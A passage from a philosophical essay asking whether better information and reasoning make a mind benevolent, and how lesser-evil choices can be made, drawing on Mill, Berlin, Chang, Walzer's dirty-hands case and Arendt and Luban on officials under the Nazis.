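He thinks our enemies usually see themselves as heroes with just motives, though this does not make them right, according to *Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?*, a LessWrong page that summarizes one of his essays. His view agrees with Baumeister and with Fiske and Rai. If it is correct, clearer thinking might help, because someone who wants to be a hero has a reason to drop a cause if he finds out that it is based on lies.

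Muddled thinking may matter most among bystanders. Rai and his colleagues suggest that when Nazis compared Jews to rats, they may have done more to reduce the German public's sympathy than to increase Nazi officials' hatred. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945, set out to test whether such language helps lead to mass murder. Propaganda of this kind is worth printing only if some readers would otherwise object. Telling people the truth about a massacre can help stop it because many of them already think massacres are wrong.

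The claim is much less convincing as an account of greed. The captain of a slave ship needed accurate figures for food, deaths and prices, and a captain with better figures made more money. He probably also told himself that Africans were inferior, and Yudkowsky could say that he needed this lie to live with what he did. That may be true of many people, who want to think well of themselves, but it is not true of every possible mind. Yudkowsky's own paperclip maximizer reasons perfectly and would kill everyone for the metal. His two positions are consistent only if people need muddled thinking to keep their decency from stopping them, so that a mind without decency could do evil while thinking clearly.

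So better information would probably have saved many of the women who were burned as witches. It would prevent revenge for insults that nobody intended, and make it harder for the public to ignore a distant massacre. It might stop a mugger who did not know how much harm he was doing, if he would have minded. It would do little for a man like Trapp, who needed courage. If a perfectly rational mind always does what it judges best, it would not share his weakness, but it might judge that obedience was best. Neither information nor skill in reasoning would make a thief honest if he prefers money to other people's safety, and a sadist could use both to find out what hurts most.

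## When every option does harm, can reason settle the choice?

A thief could leave the wallet where it is, and a sadist could let his victim go, but in other situations every option does harm. Some people suggest that this is usually so, and that what we call choosing good over evil is really choosing one evil over another. If so, a benevolent mind would need a way to tell which evil is the lesser. How far information and reasoning can help depends on how the harms compare.

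### A dam and three choices

Suppose an engineer controls a dam after weeks of rain. Everyone nearby is safe, but the dam will burst unless she releases water, and whichever gate she opens will flood something.

In one version of the story, opening the east gate would flood a wheat field, and opening the west gate would flood the same field and a farmhouse. The east gate is better in one respect and worse in none, so she needs only a good map to choose between them. A malicious engineer with the same map would open the west gate, so reasoning settles the choice only for someone who wants to do less harm. People who do want that have no reason to disagree about which gate to open, although the farmer still loses his wheat.

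In another version, opening the east gate would certainly destroy 40 homes. Opening the west gate would send the water along an old embankment that has a 30 per cent chance of failing, and a failure would destroy 200 homes. The harms are of the same kind, so the engineer can compare them on one scale. The west gate would destroy 60 homes on average (0.3 × 200), which makes the east gate the lesser evil. If a surveyor then finds that the risk is only 10 per cent, the average falls to 20 and she should open the west gate instead. She can make most of this decision using information and arithmetic, but she also has to assume that every home counts equally and that the average loss is what matters. A more cautious engineer might think it more important to avoid any chance of losing 200.

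Now suppose that the east gate would destroy the 40 homes and the west gate would destroy an ancient burial ground that another community holds sacred. She can find out what the homes would cost to rebuild and how many people visit the graves, but she can't work out from this how much the graves matter compared with the homes. She could ask people what they would pay to save each, but rich people would offer more than poor people, and some would find it insulting to put a price on their ancestors. Reasoning can still help. She might discover that only a corner of the burial ground would flood, or notice that she protected a churchyard last year and has no good reason to treat these graves differently. Even then, she may be unable to say which loss is worse.

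### One standard or many?

John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* that there must be a single standard for settling such questions. If there were several ultimate principles, he wrote, one might approve of an act that another condemned, and people would need a more general principle to decide between them. For him that principle was the general happiness, so the engineer should ask which loss would cause more unhappiness. Sidgwick likewise held that when ordinary moral rules conflict, sensible people already tend to decide by the general happiness. But he could not find a principle to settle the conflict between a person's own happiness and everyone else's.

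Mill's argument shows why an umpire would be useful, but not that one exists. He also made his own standard harder to apply by claiming that some pleasures are better in quality than others, and that people who know both kinds would not give up the higher for any amount of the lower. If he is right, happiness is not a simple quantity we can add up.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin rejected the single standard. In *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, an extract from a lecture, Berlin (1958) wrote that people have to choose between "ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute". Liberty, equality and security are all worth having for their own sake, and more of one often means less of another. He thought that ranking all values on one scale treats a moral decision as something a slide rule could in principle work out. He denied that there would be clear-cut answers even in "an ideal world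 of wholly good and rational men". If he is right, a better informed and more rational mind would still not always have an answer.

Berlin, who called his view pluralism, believed that values are objective and that people can understand why someone in a distant culture lived by values they don't share. Pluralism is easy to confuse with relativism, which he compared, in an address that *The New York Review of Books* printed in 1988, to a difference in taste, where one person prefers coffee and another champagne and nobody is wrong. A judge can feel the force of both strict justice and mercy, and a conflict between the two doesn't mean that one of them is a false value.

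Mill also knew that values conflict, so the conflict alone doesn't show that Berlin was right. A choice between values can have a right answer even if they can't be measured in a common unit. Almost everyone would break a promise to have lunch with a friend in order to pull a child out of a pond, although nobody can say how many lunches a child's life is worth. Berlin accepted much of this. He recommended trade-offs, such as so much liberty for so much equality, and said that the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering. His argument is mainly against the belief that every such choice must have a clear answer, and it allows that many do.

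### When neither option is better

If the engineer thinks neither loss is worse than the other, she might conclude that they are equally bad. She can test this by imagining that opening the east gate would now spare one garden shed in the village. If the two losses had been equal, she should now prefer to open that gate. But she would probably be as torn as before, which suggests that the losses were not equal.

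Many philosophers infer that such options cannot be compared at all. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She asks, for example, whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was better in some respects, and neither seems more creative overall. She finds the same difficulty in comparing a duty to keep promises with a requirement not to cause unnecessary pain.

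To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, Chang imagines a hopeless painter who is obviously less creative than Mozart. The painter then improves in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. No single step seems large enough to make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must still be comparable with the painter at the end. Since Mozart is neither better nor worse than Michelangelo, nor his equal, Chang concludes that they are on a par.

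Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the old puzzle about a heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, although removing enough of them obviously does. Elson argues that "comparable" is vague, as "heap" is. Chang accepts that the test with small improvements might also show only vagueness, so she argues separately against that explanation. If a man is borderline bald, we can simply decide to call him bald, and there is nothing more to find out. But if we decided to call Mozart more creative, she thinks, a real question about how he compares with Michelangelo would remain.

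The dispute affects what a rational person should do. If two options cannot be compared, she has no reason to favor either and can only pick arbitrarily. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that parity helps explain rational choice in a way that incomparability cannot, and elsewhere she suggests that a person can give herself a reason by committing to one of the options. On either view, two equally rational and benevolent engineers could open different gates without either choosing the worse option.

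### Two policies for three people

Benevolent minds can disagree even when they can measure everything on one scale. Suppose a government must choose between two policies that affect three people. A score above zero means a person's life goes well, and a score below zero means it contains more suffering than good.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 12 | 12 | −3 | 21 |
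| Policy B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Asha and Ben advise the government. Both know exactly what each life would be like, and both want all three people to do well for their own sake. Asha recommends A because it produces more welfare. Ben recommends B because nobody does badly under it, while A leaves one person suffering. They agree on every number in the table, and neither has made a mistake in adding them up.

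Ben could defend his choice by comparing people one at a time. Under A, the first two people each gain 7 and the third loses 8, so the third has more at stake than either of the others. Asha would reply that the two gains come to 14, and that it is odd to ignore one of them. Someone with an intermediate view might give suffering extra weight. If each point below zero counts *w* times, A is worth 24 − 3*w* and B is worth 15. A is then better when *w* is below 3 and B is better when it is above 3, but we can't work out from the table what *w* should be.

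They could try to settle it by imagining that they will be one of the three people without knowing which. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational person in this position would treat each place as equally likely and choose the policy with the higher average, which is A (7 against 5). Rawls used the same thought experiment to reach rules that protect the worst off, which favours B. Both methods are impartial, so impartiality doesn't decide between them. More empathy may not help either, because a mind that felt all three lives at once would still have to decide whether two people's happiness made up for the third person's misery.

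Sometimes better reasoning could resolve their disagreement. If the government could share out the benefits of policy A equally, each person would have 7. That is better for everyone than B and has the same total as A, so Ben would prefer it and Asha would have no objection. But welfare often can't be shared out. If the third person's score is −3 because policy A leaves her with a painful illness, nobody can take on part of the illness for her.

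A moral realist can say that one of the advisers is still mistaken, because it may be true that a larger total is better, or that the worst-off come first. People can disagree about a question that has a true answer, as scientists have. If moral truths are facts, at least one adviser was not fully informed. The realist may be right, but someone would have to show which principle is false, and they couldn't do that using the table or the rules of logic.

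Asha and Ben are both benevolent, whichever principle is false, so their disagreement doesn't count against the claim that a well-informed, empathic and rational mind would be benevolent. It does count against the further hope that all such minds would do the same thing, and the third person has good reason to care whether Asha or Ben is in charge. Pearce admits that a benevolent mind need not favour humans, which raises the same worry on a larger scale.

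### What remains after the right choice

Someone who makes the right choice may still have something to regret. Bernard Williams argued in "Ethical Consistency" (1965) that a conflict between obligations is more like a conflict between desires than one between beliefs. A man who discovers that two of his beliefs cannot both be true loses confidence in at least one, but if he cannot satisfy both of two desires, he goes on having both. Williams thought that an obligation can survive in the same way after a person has rightly decided not to meet it. She may still feel regret, or owe somebody an apology.

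Martha Nussbaum develops this idea in *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986) through the Greek legend of Agamemnon, whose fleet cannot sail unless he kills his daughter. Nussbaum allows that killing her may be the better of his two options. She blames him for persuading himself, once he has decided, that it is right to want her death, and for having her killed like an animal. In "The Costs of Tragedy" (2000), she separates the question of what to do from the question of whether any option is free of serious wrong. Asking only what to do can hide a problem that people could have prevented. Poor parents in India, for example, have often had to choose between sending a child to school and having the child earn money for food. The state of Kerala eased that choice by offering flexible school hours and free lunches.

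Regret alone doesn't prove that anyone has done wrong. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible, and it would be strange if he didn't, but he isn't guilty of anything. Walzer (1973) makes the stronger claim in *Political Action* that a person can do the best thing available and still be guilty.

The American political theorist Michael Walzer imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. When he travels to the colony to negotiate, he learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, timed to explode within twenty-four hours. His officials have captured a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the bombs are, and they ask for permission to torture him. The politician has always believed that torture is abominable, but he orders it for the sake of the people in the buildings.

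Walzer thinks the politician should have given the order and that he has committed a moral crime. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands. Walzer contrasts the politician with a soldier in Augustine who is sad about killing in a just war but does not believe he has done wrong. Sadness isn't enough for the politician, because he has broken a rule that still applies to him. His readiness to admit his guilt is our only evidence that he is a good man and was not just looking for an excuse.

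Utilitarians find this confused, since if torturing the prisoner was the right thing to do, it cannot also have been wrong. Walzer considers three ways of developing their view:

- A good decision depends only on the circumstances and likely results. Someone who reasoned this way from childhood would have no scruples to overcome. Walzer replies that we learn moral rules together and have to explain ourselves to each other when we break them.
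- Moral rules are only summaries of what has worked in the past, so nobody does wrong by breaking one for good reason. Walzer answers that people who break them usually make excuses as well as giving reasons. When Hamlet tells his mother that he must be cruel only to be kind, he admits that he is being cruel.
- Guilt is useful because it makes people slow to break good rules. Walzer objects that someone who believed that his guilt was merely useful would have no reason to think he was guilty, and would probably stop feeling it.

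Walzer illustrates the last point with a firing squad in which some rifles contain blanks, so nobody knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is just, it is good to spare the men some pain this way. But suppose one of them believes the prisoner is innocent and takes part for some overriding reason. If the trick comforts him, he can't have taken his belief very seriously.

Walzer convincingly describes how decent people think and talk, but this doesn't prove that the politician is guilty. People might feel guilty about a justified act because they were brought up to. The utilitarian R. M. Hare explained such conflicts in roughly this way, as clashes between simple rules learned in childhood and more careful reasoning that can settle the matter. Walzer's politician also has better information than most officials do. If the prisoner knows nothing or names the wrong building, the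 torture saves nobody. Someone who thinks torture is wrong whatever the consequences would refuse either way.

But if Walzer is right, even a perfectly benevolent mind could do wrong. In the politician's position, it would have to torture a man or let others die, and it would be guilty of wrongdoing if it chose torture. Knowing more and reasoning better might help it find the bombs another way, but if there were no other way, they would not clear it of guilt for the torture.

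### Arendt's warning

After the Second World War, many German officials said they had stayed in their jobs to prevent something worse. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), Arendt attacks this defence, warning that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". The Nazi government had used the same reasoning to its advantage by introducing measures against the Jews gradually. People accepted each one on the ground that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

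Each official could have been right that his own step was the lesser evil when he took it. But he was comparing a new law with a slightly harsher one, and he should also have asked where the laws were leading. A mind with good memory and foresight would be less likely to make this mistake. Arendt also objected that adults who obey a government support it, and that no government could survive if enough people withdrew their support. Foresight does not answer this objection, because an official who knows where his government is heading still helps it if he keeps working for it.

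Arendt admired the few who refused to take part. She thought they had asked whether they could live with themselves after doing certain things and decided they could not, rather than applying better rules than their neighbours. She accepted that they might have been powerless to change anything, and thought real powerlessness was a valid excuse. But an official who could save a hundred people by staying is not powerless. If he leaves so that he can live with himself, they may die, and someone who cared about them for their own sake would find that hard to justify.

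The legal philosopher David Luban, in *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021), at first leaned towards Arendt's view but changed his mind after studying two lawyers who stayed. Helmuth James von Moltke worked for German military intelligence, where he tried to make the army obey international law. He argued against war crimes even when he was alone against twenty-five others, and he was executed for his part in the resistance. Bernhard Lösener was a convinced Nazi who became the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews. He helped draft the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which stripped Jews of citizenship, and fought for clauses that reduced the number of people they covered.

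Lösener probably saved more people than Moltke did, but Luban doubts that this settles how we should judge him. Lösener counted people the law exempted on paper, but exemption did not always protect them. He claimed to have talked Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, into sparing 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages, although Himmler may have had other reasons. Lösener also held the job for ten years and wrote little about what he did between his legal battles. Luban grants that staying may still have been the right choice, but holds Lösener responsible for the laws he helped write.

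Neither man seems to have forgotten what he was doing, so Arendt's warning does not hold for everyone. Luban suspects that they kept their judgement by resisting, since someone who argues against a policy has to keep remembering why it is wrong. He thinks that staying is justified only for people who actually resist, and who have enough allies and freedom of action to achieve something. An official who keeps saving her resistance for a more important issue may never resist at all. Arendt is right that the government would fall if everyone quit, but Luban answers that very few people will. If someone can do real good by staying, the argument for the lesser evil is that the victims would suffer the greater one if she refused.

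### Are all choices between evils?

Nearly every choice means giving up some good. A woman who gives £50 to a hospital doesn't give it to a school, and some child may go without a book. If that made her gift a choice between evils, nearly every choice would be one, and the phrase would be uninformative. The phrase is more useful if we keep it for cases in which every option does serious harm or wrong. The dam and the hidden bombs are such cases, and so are many decisions in war and medicine.

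Much of what people call evil doesn't involve a choice between harms. As Arendt points out, the Nazis murdered people who posed no danger to them, against their own military interests, so the murders weren't needed to avoid something worse. Major Trapp's men at Józefów could step out if they were willing to look like cowards, which is a trivial harm compared with shooting families. People in such positions often call what they are doing the lesser evil, but that is false if the greater evil is imaginary or they have a decent alternative. Facts and careful reasoning can help a great deal here by exposing the excuse, though they won't stop someone who is willing to do harm without one.

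Berlin thought that some conflicts between values can never be resolved, yet he warned against exaggerating them. He pointed out that people in very different societies have largely agreed about good and evil, and he saw no justification for compromise over slavery, gas chambers or torture for pleasure. A pluralist can consistently believe both that liberty and equality have no final ranking and that cruelty for its own sake is simply evil.

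A mind looks for the lesser of two evils only if it already wants to spare people harm, and working out which harm is smaller does not create that wish. Socrates said that nobody takes the greater of two evils when he could take the lesser, but this is true only of someone who regards both as evils.
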